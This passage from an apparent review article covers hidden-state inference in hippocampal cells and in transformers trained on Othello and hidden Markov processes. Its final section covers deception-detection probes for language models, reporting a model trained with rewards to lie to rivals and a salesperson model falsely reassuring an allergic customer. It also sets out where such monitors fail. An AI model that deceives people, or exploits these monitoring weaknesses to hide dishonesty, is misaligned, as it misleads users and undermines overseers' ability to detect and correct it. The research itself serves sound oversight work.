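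Some recurrent networks did end up with uncorrelated activity, including one whose neurons competed with each other and learned by a simple rule based on spike timing. But they separated the parts of the corridor in a different order from the mice. Only the clone-structured model consistently reproduced the mice's order, separating first the grey stretches within a corridor, then the stretch before the far reward, and then the one before the near reward.

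This match is better evidence than a match to the final state, which several models achieved, but it is a match to an average. Individual mice varied, and some had strongly separated activity from the beginning. Neurons are also unlikely to literally implement the clone model's learning algorithm, and Sun and colleagues say that further work is needed to explain the order fully. The result is stronger evidence that CA1 activity reflects inferred hidden states than that this particular model explains how those states arise.

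### Place-like units in networks that never navigate

Place fields might also come from something simpler than a model of sequences. Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models*, obtained place-like patterns from a general concept-learning algorithm that groups similar inputs. Because the possible inputs in an open room are spread fairly evenly, the groups tile the floor.

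In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love placed a virtual agent in a simulated laboratory and fed its views from 289 positions, in 24 directions each, into networks built to recognise objects in photographs. Many units met common criteria for place cells, for *head-direction cells*, which fire when an animal faces a certain way, or for cells that respond to the edges of a space. Such units also appeared in untrained networks, whose weights were random. With or without training, a weighted sum of the units' activity gave the agent's location well above chance on views not used to fit the sum.

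They then removed the units that looked most like place cells and fitted a new decoder to the rest. Accuracy barely changed, even after removing a large proportion, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights reduced accuracy more, but location could still be decoded. Information about location was spread across the network rather than concentrated in the units that looked most like place cells.

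The reviews published alongside the paper raise several objections. One reviewer notes that most of the place-like units also depended strongly on direction, as a unit responding to a particular view would, while many hippocampal cells don't. The same reviewer found the example fields weaker than those in brains and the criteria apparently looser. Another points out that place cells and head-direction cells persist in the dark, where a network driven only by images would have nothing to respond to. A third notes that the analysis leaves out grid cells, which are central to the spatial account. The case for place cells also rests partly on experiments in which manipulating the cells changes what animals do, and decoding from an artificial network can't address that evidence.

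Luo, Mok and Love reply that they are offering a null model, a baseline that claims about spatial cells should beat, and not a theory of the hippocampus. The result is useful as a null model. It shows that a place field can arise in a system without a map, memory or training, simply because views change gradually as the agent moves. A place field on its own is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents location. But the removal experiment tests only what an observer can decode, so it doesn't show that a rat could do without its place cells.

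### The case for space

Place fields are not the only evidence for the spatial account. Animals can keep track of where they are by adding up their own movements, which is called *path integration*. *Grid cells*, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Nothing in an ordinary room has this pattern, so it is hard to see what sensory feature could produce it. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, interpret grid cells as precise codes for path integration, within biological limits. Head-direction cells are also hard to explain as responses to views. When an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, the cells' preferred directions all rotate together, even for cells that fire when the animal has its back to the landmark.

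Place cells may differ from grid cells in this respect. According to *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, artificial networks trained on path integration develop grid-like activity, while networks trained to reconstruct their sensory input develop place-like activity. Raju and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that place cells can form and keep working without normal grid cells. They treat grid cells as an optional aid that would help most in the middle of an empty box, where there are few other cues to location.

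Place fields that persist in the dark are strong evidence against a purely visual explanation, but weaker evidence against the clone model, because its transitions depend on the agent's actions. When an observation is uninformative, it eliminates no clones, and the model updates its previous probabilities using only the agent's actions. This is a form of path integration, and it would drift if the actions were unreliable, as an animal's path integration does.

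The two accounts also often agree. When Raju and colleagues gave their agent fixed directions of movement instead of left and right turns, the model learned exactly one clone for each square of the room. Each hidden state was then a location, so it is correct to call the clones place cells. In *The hippocampus as a generative model*, Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) take the similar view that place cells can represent a location the animal infers from its senses, and that splitter cells show it sometimes infers something more abstract. Most early experiments used open boxes and simple foraging, where location and hidden state would rarely differ. They do differ when the same place has different consequences on different occasions, as in the two corridors.

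### Tracked position and inferred position

Even if the latent variable z is a location, it may differ from the location the experimenter's camera records. A rat in the dark may misjudge where it is, and its neurons would then fire according to its estimated location instead of its actual one.

Garon, Keeley and Williams (2026), in *Tracking the Fidelity of Internal Neural Representations with Error-In-Variables Regression*, developed a way to measure this gap. An ordinary tuning curve assumes that a neuron's average activity is f(s). They assume that it is f(z), where

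z = s + ε

and ε is the difference between the internal and the measured value at each moment. The method estimates f for every neuron and ε for every moment together. This is possible because many neurons recorded at once share the same z: if they all fire as though the animal were 20 centimetres further left, the simplest explanation is that the internal position is off by 20 centimetres.

A parameter κ sets how closely z has to follow the measured variable s. When κ is very large, z equals s and the method produces ordinary tuning curves. When κ is near zero, the method infers z from the neural activity alone. Garon and colleagues choose the κ that best predicts data they held back, so κ also measures how closely the neural activity follows s.

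They first applied the method to mouse head-direction cells recorded in the light, in the dark, and with the head fixed on a floating platform. Ordinary tuning curves flattened in the dark and flattened further under head fixation, which would normally suggest that the cells had lost their tuning. But tuning to the inferred direction mostly stayed the same. The cells still represented a consistent direction, but it no longer matched the direction the mouse was facing. Fidelity was lowest under head fixation in all 11 sessions with enough data. The effect of darkness was less certain, since fidelity was lower than in the light in only 10 of 13 sessions.

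Grid cells from four rats gave similar results. The typical gap between inferred and tracked position was 14 to 29 centimetres in the light and 20 to 33 in the dark. Maps of the cells' firing in the dark were blurred when Garon and colleagues plotted them against tracked position, and much sharper when they used inferred position.

Some sharpening is almost guaranteed, because the method infers position from the same spikes it then plots. A better test used data recorded in the dark and left out of the fitting. On these data, the method decoded the rat's true position most accurately at intermediate values of κ, so allowing for an internal error helped predict where the rat actually was.

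These findings support the spatial account for head-direction and grid cells, since a spatial variable still organises their activity when it no longer matches the animal's actual direction or position. Garon and colleagues did not analyse place cells. Their method also assumes that z is the same kind of variable as s, a direction for head-direction cells and a position for grid cells. If applied to the mice in the two corridors, it could show that a mouse had misjudged its position, but it has no variable for which corridor the mouse believed it was in.

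### Comparing codes for a trajectory

Garon and colleagues also found that the gap between inferred and tracked position rises and falls with the theta rhythm, a brain oscillation of roughly 6 to 12 cycles a second. This fits earlier work on the hippocampus. *Neuronal sequences during theta rely on behavior-dependent spatial maps* (Parra-Barrero, Diba and Cheng, 2021) describes how the position that place cells indicate starts behind the animal in each theta cycle and sweeps ahead of it.

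In *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, Ujfalussy and Orbán (2022) used these sweeps to compare codes for uncertainty. A rat should be less certain about where it will be than about where it has just been, so uncertainty should rise during every sweep without the experimenter having to create it. They simulated each code to predict what should change during a sweep, then looked for that change in CA1 recordings from four rats foraging in a box two metres square.

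| Code | Expected as the sweep moves into the future | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic population code | Fewer spikes | Most spikes near the end of the sweep |
| Distributed distributional code | A more diverse set of active cells | No consistent change |
| Most likely trajectory only, without uncertainty | Distance from the rat's true path grows faster than the differences between successive sweeps | The opposite |
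| Neural sampling code | Differences between successive sweeps grow faster than distance from the true path | This pattern, in all eight sessions |

The evidence for sampling was stronger than in Ujfalussy and Orbán's main simulations. They attribute this to successive sweeps tending to go to opposite sides, which would cover possible futures more efficiently than independent draws.

The comparison is unusually direct, and Haefner and colleagues credit it with not assuming how the rat updates its beliefs about location. But they point out that it assumes that z is the rat's trajectory, and they doubt that the conclusions would hold if CA1 represents something broader. The decoder works from place fields, so it turns any pattern of activity into a position, whatever the activity represents. If the neurons switched between two hidden states that shared a location, the decoder's output could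 show a jump across the box.

Ujfalussy and Orbán tested one version of this possibility, that the neurons used one map when the rats searched at random and another when they returned to a known food well. The rats alternated between these two phases, and most cells had the same place fields in both, so switching maps between phases doesn't explain the variability. The task had no laps or identical corridors, so location is a more reasonable choice of z here than for Sun and colleagues' mice.

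The clone model and the sampling result conflict as they stand. Raju and colleagues set each clone's activity equal to its posterior probability, which makes their model a distributed distributional code over hidden states. More clones should therefore be active at once when the model is less certain, but Ujfalussy and Orbán found no sign of this as the sweeps moved into the future. One way to reconcile the two is to suppose that CA1 samples hidden states, expressing one possible sequence in each theta cycle. Testing this would require a task like the two corridors and decoding the sweeps into hidden states instead of positions.

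## Networks trained on data with known hidden variables

Researchers cannot look up which hidden states a mouse infers as it runs along a corridor. When they train an artificial network, however, they can write the program that generates the training data and so know every hidden variable in it. In Othello, the hidden variable is the state of the board, which the list of moves determines completely. In a hidden Markov process, the output only partly reveals the hidden state, so even a perfect observer remains uncertain about it.

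### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, with black moving first. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a square can go from black to white and back several times in a game.

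In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next square. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a second network, trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

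Here the observation o is the list of moves so far, and the activity r is a list of 512 numbers at each layer. Li and colleagues chose the colour of each square (black, white or empty) as their label s, and trained probes to read it from r. Linear probes, which compute weighted sums, were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Their error was about 27% on an untrained network, so training seemed to have made little difference. Probes with a hidden layer of their own, which can also compute non-linear functions, were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

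They also tested whether the network uses this representation. They took a position, adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and let the network finish its prediction. If later layers rely on the representation, the network should predict the legal moves on the altered board. Each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed counted as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

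### Colour is ownership times turn

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. In the same tests, linear probes for black and white reached at most 75%, while non-linear ones reached 98.7%.

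To explain the difference with arithmetic, let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

| Disc | Player to move | Ownership m | Turn t | Colour c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
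| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

In every row, c = m × t. Suppose the activations contain m and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe for colour then computes

f = am + bt + d

and answers "black" if f is positive and "white" if it is negative. In the two rows with a black disc, f is a + b + d and −a − b + d, which add up to 2d. In the two rows with a white disc, f is −a + b + d and a − b + d, which also add up to 2d. A probe that got every row right would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative. No choice of a, b and d can do this.

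On odd-numbered moves, Black is always to move, so t is always +1 and colour equals ownership. On these moves alone, a linear probe for colour would work perfectly by reading ownership. On even-numbered moves, colour is the reverse of ownership, and the same probe would work with its sign flipped. When the two kinds of move are mixed, the two relations cancel. Averaged over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares hold discs, so a probe that recognised all 30 empty squares and picked colours at random for the rest would be right on about 47 squares, or 73%. The probe's actual score is close to this.

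A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself. For values of +1 and −1, m × t equals |m + t| − 1, which takes only two hidden units to compute. The success of the non-linear probes in 2022 was therefore compatible with the network representing ownership in a very simple code and the probe computing the colour. The code looked complicated because the researchers had probed for colour, which the network didn't represent directly.

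Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" and illustrate it with Newton's law, in which gravitational force depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a network that calculates this force had a neuron whose activity equalled the squared distance, a researcher would call the code linear when looking for squared distance but non-linear when looking for distance.

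### Evidence for ownership besides the probe

Relabelling may make a linear code too easy to find. If a non-linear probe can decode a variable, the probe's hidden units already supply labels that a linear probe could read, and a researcher could try different labels until one worked. So choosing ownership as the label needs support beyond the probe's accuracy.

The rules of Othello give some reason to think the network tracks "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs ends in one of the player's own, whichever colour is to move. A network that tracked colours would need one version of each rule for black and another for white. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions to later ones, attended only to the current player's moves, and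 others only to the opponent's.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler intervention, with no step-by-step search. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" vector to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. The 2022 interventions couldn't distinguish ownership from colour, since changing a disc's colour while the turn stays the same also changes its owner. A fixed vector provides better evidence because a "black" vector would have to turn discs into "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, whereas a "mine" vector would have the same effect on every move.

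The represented board does not fully explain how the network predicts moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at a layer before the one where the probe first gets the whole board right. This becomes more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a shortcut may be enough. Yet changing the represented board in these late positions still changed the predictions, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for predicting moves, or that it makes a quick first guess and refines it using the board.

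In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) described each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty, which square the last move filled and which discs it flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity. In a typical rule, one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move.

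To test these rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern and checked whether the network stopped predicting the matching move. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the move legal, this happened in 0.76% of cases. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the network can usually predict the move without them. More than half of the neurons in the layer have no short rule of this kind. The result shows that ownership gives short descriptions, but Singh and colleagues didn't test rules written in terms of colour, so it doesn't show whether those would be longer.

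### Objections to the Othello probes

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object that probes can pick up accidental correlations, and that a separate probe for each square doesn't show how the network arranges the whole board. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and searched for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, in one version without using matched pairs of positions. The aligned representations were highly similar, and plots of the moves showed the board's layout.

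Yuan and Søgaard consider this agreement between models stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. It makes the board less likely to be an accident of one network or one probe. But several models could share a representation of colour as easily as one of ownership, so their agreement doesn't show which variable they represent. Yuan and Søgaard also found that when each model had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate on synthetic games rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

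Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, accept the labels "mine" and "yours" but question whether the directions are separate. Linear probes produce 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, without relating a square to its neighbours or "mine" on one square to "mine" on another. Their alternative probe learns one vector u for each square and one vector v for each label, and converts the network's activity into a matrix B. The score for a label on a square is uᵀBv.

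This probe was about 99% accurate with 58% as many parameters as the linear one, and its square vectors reflected the rows and columns of the board. Interventions based on it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Lee and colleagues could also recalculate the earlier linear directions from the probe's parameters, so they suggest that such directions may be projections of a richer structure. The square vectors in their intervention tests had 52 dimensions, only modestly fewer than the 64 that would be enough to treat every square independently. Their result adds detail about how the network organises ownership, but doesn't support describing the squares by colour instead.

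### The token, the hidden state and the belief

The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board. When the hidden state is uncertain, as it is for a rat finding its way in the dark, activity might follow the latest token, the true hidden state, or the belief about that state. The *belief* is the posterior p(z|o), where z is the hidden state and o is the sequence of tokens so far.

Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random, flips it repeatedly, and calls out the results. Coin A gives heads 80% of the time and coin B gives heads 20% of the time. The sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 with coin A and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 with coin B. Because the coins were equally likely at the start, the belief in coin A after this sequence is 0.128/(0.128 + 0.032) = 0.80. If all three flips are tails instead, the probabilities are 0.008 with coin A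 and 0.512 with coin B, and the belief in coin A is 0.015.

| Sequence | Last token | Belief in coin A | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHT | T | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| TTT | T | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| HTH | H | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The sequences HHT and TTT end in the same token but lead to very different beliefs about which coin was flipped. HHT and HTH lead to the same belief, although they end in different tokens. If a network receives only the flips, its activity cannot follow the true coin exactly, because HHT comes from coin B one time in five and nothing in the sequence shows when this has happened.

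The researcher who generated the data knows which coin was used and could use it as the label s. If a network calculated the belief perfectly, a probe for the true coin would be right on 89.6% of three-flip sequences. Its mistakes would all be on misleading sequences, such as HHT from coin B. No calculation on three flips can do better, so these mistakes would not be a fault in the probe or the network. By contrast, a network that gave coin A a probability of 0.6 after HHT would have calculated the belief incorrectly, whichever coin was used.

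Even when a probe targets the belief, the choice of scale affects how well it fits. Each head multiplies the odds of coin A by four and each tail divides them by four, so the log odds are proportional to the number of heads minus the number of tails. The belief is a curved function of that difference. If a network stored the log odds, a linear probe for the belief would fit imperfectly, much as the colour probe did in Othello.

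### A fractal in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for beliefs of this kind in transformers trained on *hidden Markov processes*. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The coins are a special case in which the state never changes.

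The main example is a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 90% and switches to each of the others with probability 5%. It then emits the token matching its new state 85% of the time, and each of the other tokens 7.5% of the time. An ideal observer updates its belief about the hidden state after every token, much as the clone model of the hippocampus does, except that a token that is unlikely in a given state makes that state less probable without ruling it out.

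The observer starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After the token A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the observer first allows for a possible switch of state, which changes the belief to about (0.77, 0.11, 0.11). The observer then multiplies each state's probability by that state's probability of emitting B and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If B comes before A instead, the first two numbers are swapped.

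Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner and complete uncertainty in the centre. Seeing the token A pulls every point towards one corner, which turns the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. B and C do the same for the other corners. After each further token, every copy contains three smaller copies, and repeating this produces a fractal. The theory therefore predicts this fractal before anyone looks inside a network.

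Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3. They then recorded its *residual stream*, a list of 64 numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. For each input sequence, they calculated the ideal belief b with Bayes' rule and fitted a linear regression from the activity to the belief:

b ≈ Wr + k

The weights W and constants k are the same for all sequences. Since b lies in a triangle, the regression amounts to finding a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional activations. In this projection, the activations formed the predicted fractal.

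A regression on 64 dimensions might find a pattern that isn't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the network's architecture alone did not produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, keeping the overall shape but breaking the link to the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

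The latest token and the true hidden state each have only three possible values, so either would produce three clusters rather than a fractal. The activity followed a variable that describes the evidence about the state and changes with every token, even while the state stays the same. A researcher who used only the true state as a label would have found a good but imperfect match and might have attributed the mismatch to noise.

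### Different beliefs, same prediction

In these experiments, the activity could also represent the probability of the next token, which the network is trained to output. In the coin example, the probability of heads is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief in coin A, so any linear probe that can read one can read the other. The same is true of Mess3, where the fractal would look much the same if the network represented only next-token probabilities.

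A second process, Random-Random-XOR, separates an observer's belief about the hidden state from the prediction of the next token. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. An observer who knows where each group of three starts will give the second bit equal odds of being 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but must remember the first bit to predict the third. An observer who starts without knowing where the groups begin can pass through 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token.

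Shai and colleagues decoded beliefs from the network and measured the distances between pairs of them. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances (R² = 0.95), and distances between the ideal next-token predictions accounted for 31%. The activity therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token and would matter only later.

Shai and colleagues could decode these beliefs only from the activations of all layers together, though, not from any single layer. The theory allows for this, since the last layer only has to encode the next prediction and can discard the rest. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear code is a result of training rather than a requirement for good prediction. They didn't intervene on the activations, which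 left open whether the network used the beliefs.

### Approximate beliefs

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, each update building on the last. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so it has to compute the belief another way. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a single-layer transformer does this for Mess3. Its attention heads add up one contribution from each earlier token, each pointing towards the corner of the triangle for that token. Older tokens count for less. In a version of the process with a 15% chance of switching to each of the other two states, a token's weight is multiplied by 0.55 with every step.

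Simple addition ignores how the tokens interact, so it gives the wrong beliefs. The activations at this stage form a different fractal from that of the ideal beliefs. The second half of the layer, which transforms each position separately, then bends this fractal into approximately the right shape. A researcher who looked only at the halfway point would find that the ideal belief described the activity poorly, even though the rest of the layer goes on to approximate it.

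The beliefs decoded at the end of training are also only approximate. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original experiment. The decoded beliefs and the predictions both kept getting closer to the ideal. In one network that trained for ten times longer still, the error stopped falling, rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a nearby arrangement that it can express, since a transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact posterior. The details of that explanation don't yet fit the data, and it is based on a single long run. Still, the activity appears to follow the network's own approximation, q(z|o) in the earlier notation, rather than the exact posterior that the researcher calculates.

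The hidden states may also differ from those the researcher had in mind, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences and the network is trained only on the sequences. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested an extreme case, using processes that no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate. One of these processes can be described compactly by the state of a single quantum bit. The networks that learned it were ordinary software, but their activations matched beliefs about the quantum bit, and matched them better than beliefs over a finite approximation with classical states. This held for both transformers and recurrent networks, while networks with random weights gave a much poorer fit. These results suggest that networks represent beliefs over the smallest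 model that predicts the data, whether or not anyone would think of its states as things in the world.

### Several hidden variables at once

A joint belief over many hidden variables would need far more dimensions than any network has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream of tokens. Nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five processes. A joint belief over them varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces of that activity.

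They then replaced some tokens at random. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, the beliefs about the five parts depend on one another, and keeping them separate loses some information. The networks still learned separate beliefs first, within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information, but with light noise they stayed close to separate beliefs throughout training. The generative model that best describes a network's activity may therefore be simpler than the true one, even when researchers know exactly how the data arose.

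*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to two simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. The transformer again represented beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of its activity, and linear probes recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence and left the other unchanged. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new combination of beliefs implied. This is good evidence that the network uses these beliefs, which the original Mess3 experiment did not provide, although the method did not work for every process the researchers tried.

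### Language models as observers

All of these networks were trained on the process they were later tested on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, asked whether ordinary language models form such beliefs about a process they first encounter in a prompt. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, most of which they had designed for the study. A model has to infer from the prompt both how the process works and which state it is in now. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, linear probes could read the ideal belief from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

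A probe can apparently get much of that score from activations that record the last few letters rather than beliefs. When Balcells and colleagues used sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before, probes for the original process's beliefs still did surprisingly well in three of the four families of processes. For most processes, however, the score was higher on the genuine sequences.

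Balcells and colleagues also checked whether next-token probabilities could account for the result. They could for Mess3, as the theory requires. In two of the new families, Wing and Strata, the activations gave a better estimate of the belief than the correct next-token probabilities did. In intervention tests, writing a new belief into the last ten positions moved the output towards what that belief predicts, especially in the last third of the layers, while writing in a random belief did not. However, the next-token probabilities are part of the belief, so this effect might come from them alone. Balcells and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose processes the models predicted well, and that the models might represent some other feature from which beliefs happen to be decodable.

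Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the same kind of shape in a language model, Gemma-2-9B, without choosing a hidden process first. Levinson found 13 groups of features whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Features can cover such a shape by accident, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted anything that no single feature did. For points near the corners, it clearly did in three groups. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so Levinson had no ideal belief to compare the shapes with.

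## Reading concepts such as deception out of language models

Researchers who study ordinary language models have no known hidden states to check against, so they rely on labels such as "deceptive". They train probes on these labels partly because they hope to monitor models for dishonesty, and some probes score very well on new texts from the same source. But such a probe may be detecting anything else that changes along with the label.

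### Five variables under one label

When a researcher labels a model's answer "deceptive", any of the following may be true:

- The statement is false.
- The model takes it to be false, in the sense that it would answer differently if someone simply asked.
- The prompt calls for deception.
- The model is playing a role.
- The model means to mislead someone.

Falsehood, lying as a subject, misleading effects and intent to mislead do not always occur together. A model with outdated information can make a false statement that it represents as true. A model that helps an actor rehearse a liar's lines misleads nobody. A model can also mislead with true statements by omitting an important one. Intent to mislead is the hardest of these to establish, because it would require something like a goal, and the text of an answer rarely shows whether the model has one.

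*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the data behind eight published probes, and the table below compares three of the training sets. One contains simple true and false statements, for example about where cities are. Another consists of *instruction pairs*, in which the same true fact follows an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. In the third, a role-play set, the model answers as a character who has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive.

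| | True and false statements | Instruction pairs | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Changes with the label | Never | Changes with the label |
| The model takes it to be false | Changes with the label | Never | Changes with the label |
| The prompt calls for deception | Never | Changes with the label | Changes with the label |
| The model plays a role | Never | Always | Always |
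| The model means to mislead | Probably never | Unknown | Unknown, though the character does |

The first two rows match in every column because the researchers chose facts that models know. A probe trained on these sets therefore cannot learn from the labels whether to track what is false or what the model believes is false. In the role-play set, the prompt changes along with both. Instruction pairs contain no false statements, so the label only records which instruction came before the statement. When two variables agree on every training text, a probe that reads the wrong one can still score perfectly on those texts. The probe for false statements in the earlier example read the wrong variable and was still right 90% of the time.

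### A probe that ranks the truth backwards

Studies of these probes mostly report the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher on the probe than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two deceptive texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The deceptive text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC near zero means the honest text scores higher in almost every pair.

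Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing* and shows its effect in a small game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully when an ally asks and flip when a rival asks. With allies, the truth and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could have learned either. With rivals, the two are always opposite. Swapping the labels reverses whether each pair is ranked correctly, so the probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to one on these trials.

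Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A truth probe trained on ally trials then had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, which means that it predicted the prescribed answer with an AUC of 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of trial read the truth from the same activations with an AUC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score isn't evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The truth matches the prescribed answer on ally trials and is its opposite on rival trials, just as an Othello disc's colour depends on both ownership and turn. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role can compute the truth, so the second probe can't have worked by combining them, and the activations must contain the truth in a more direct form.

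The prompt states the bit, however, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. None of the models that Jayabahu tested deceived reliably when they had to infer the bit. Aliasing also doesn't always invert a probe. In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained under different system prompts were both perfect on ally trials, so their accuracy there could not show which one would track the truth on rival trials. Their AUCs for the truth on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

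### Honest texts that set off the probes

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published probes, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play, on texts that look deceptive but mislead nobody. Both read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. In some tests, the model completed facts sarcastically or played "wrong answers only", a game in which a false answer follows the rules. In another, it played an actor in rehearsal and recited a line such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The probes classified between 87% and 100% of these texts as deceptive.

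The probes did better when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, raising false alarms less than 36% of the time. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe raised false alarms 96% of the time and the instruction-pair probe only 4% of the time. Two "deception probes" for the same model can therefore detect quite different things.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, to false information or to deception as a topic. The tests don't separate those possibilities, because the actor's line is untrue, belongs to a role and comes from a story about lying. One of the better results, the low rate of false alarms on a visiting alien's answers, is weak evidence about how the probes treat harmless falsehoods, because in the published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

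The opposite design keeps the answer fixed and changes the context. In an example from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a model playing a salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. The shirt is cotton in one version of the system prompt and not in the other. Because the answers are identical, any difference in a probe's scores must come from the context. But the deceptive version also tells the model that it badly needs a high reward and will get one if the customer buys the shirt, so the difference could come from this incentive rather than the falsehood.

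### Personas and compliance

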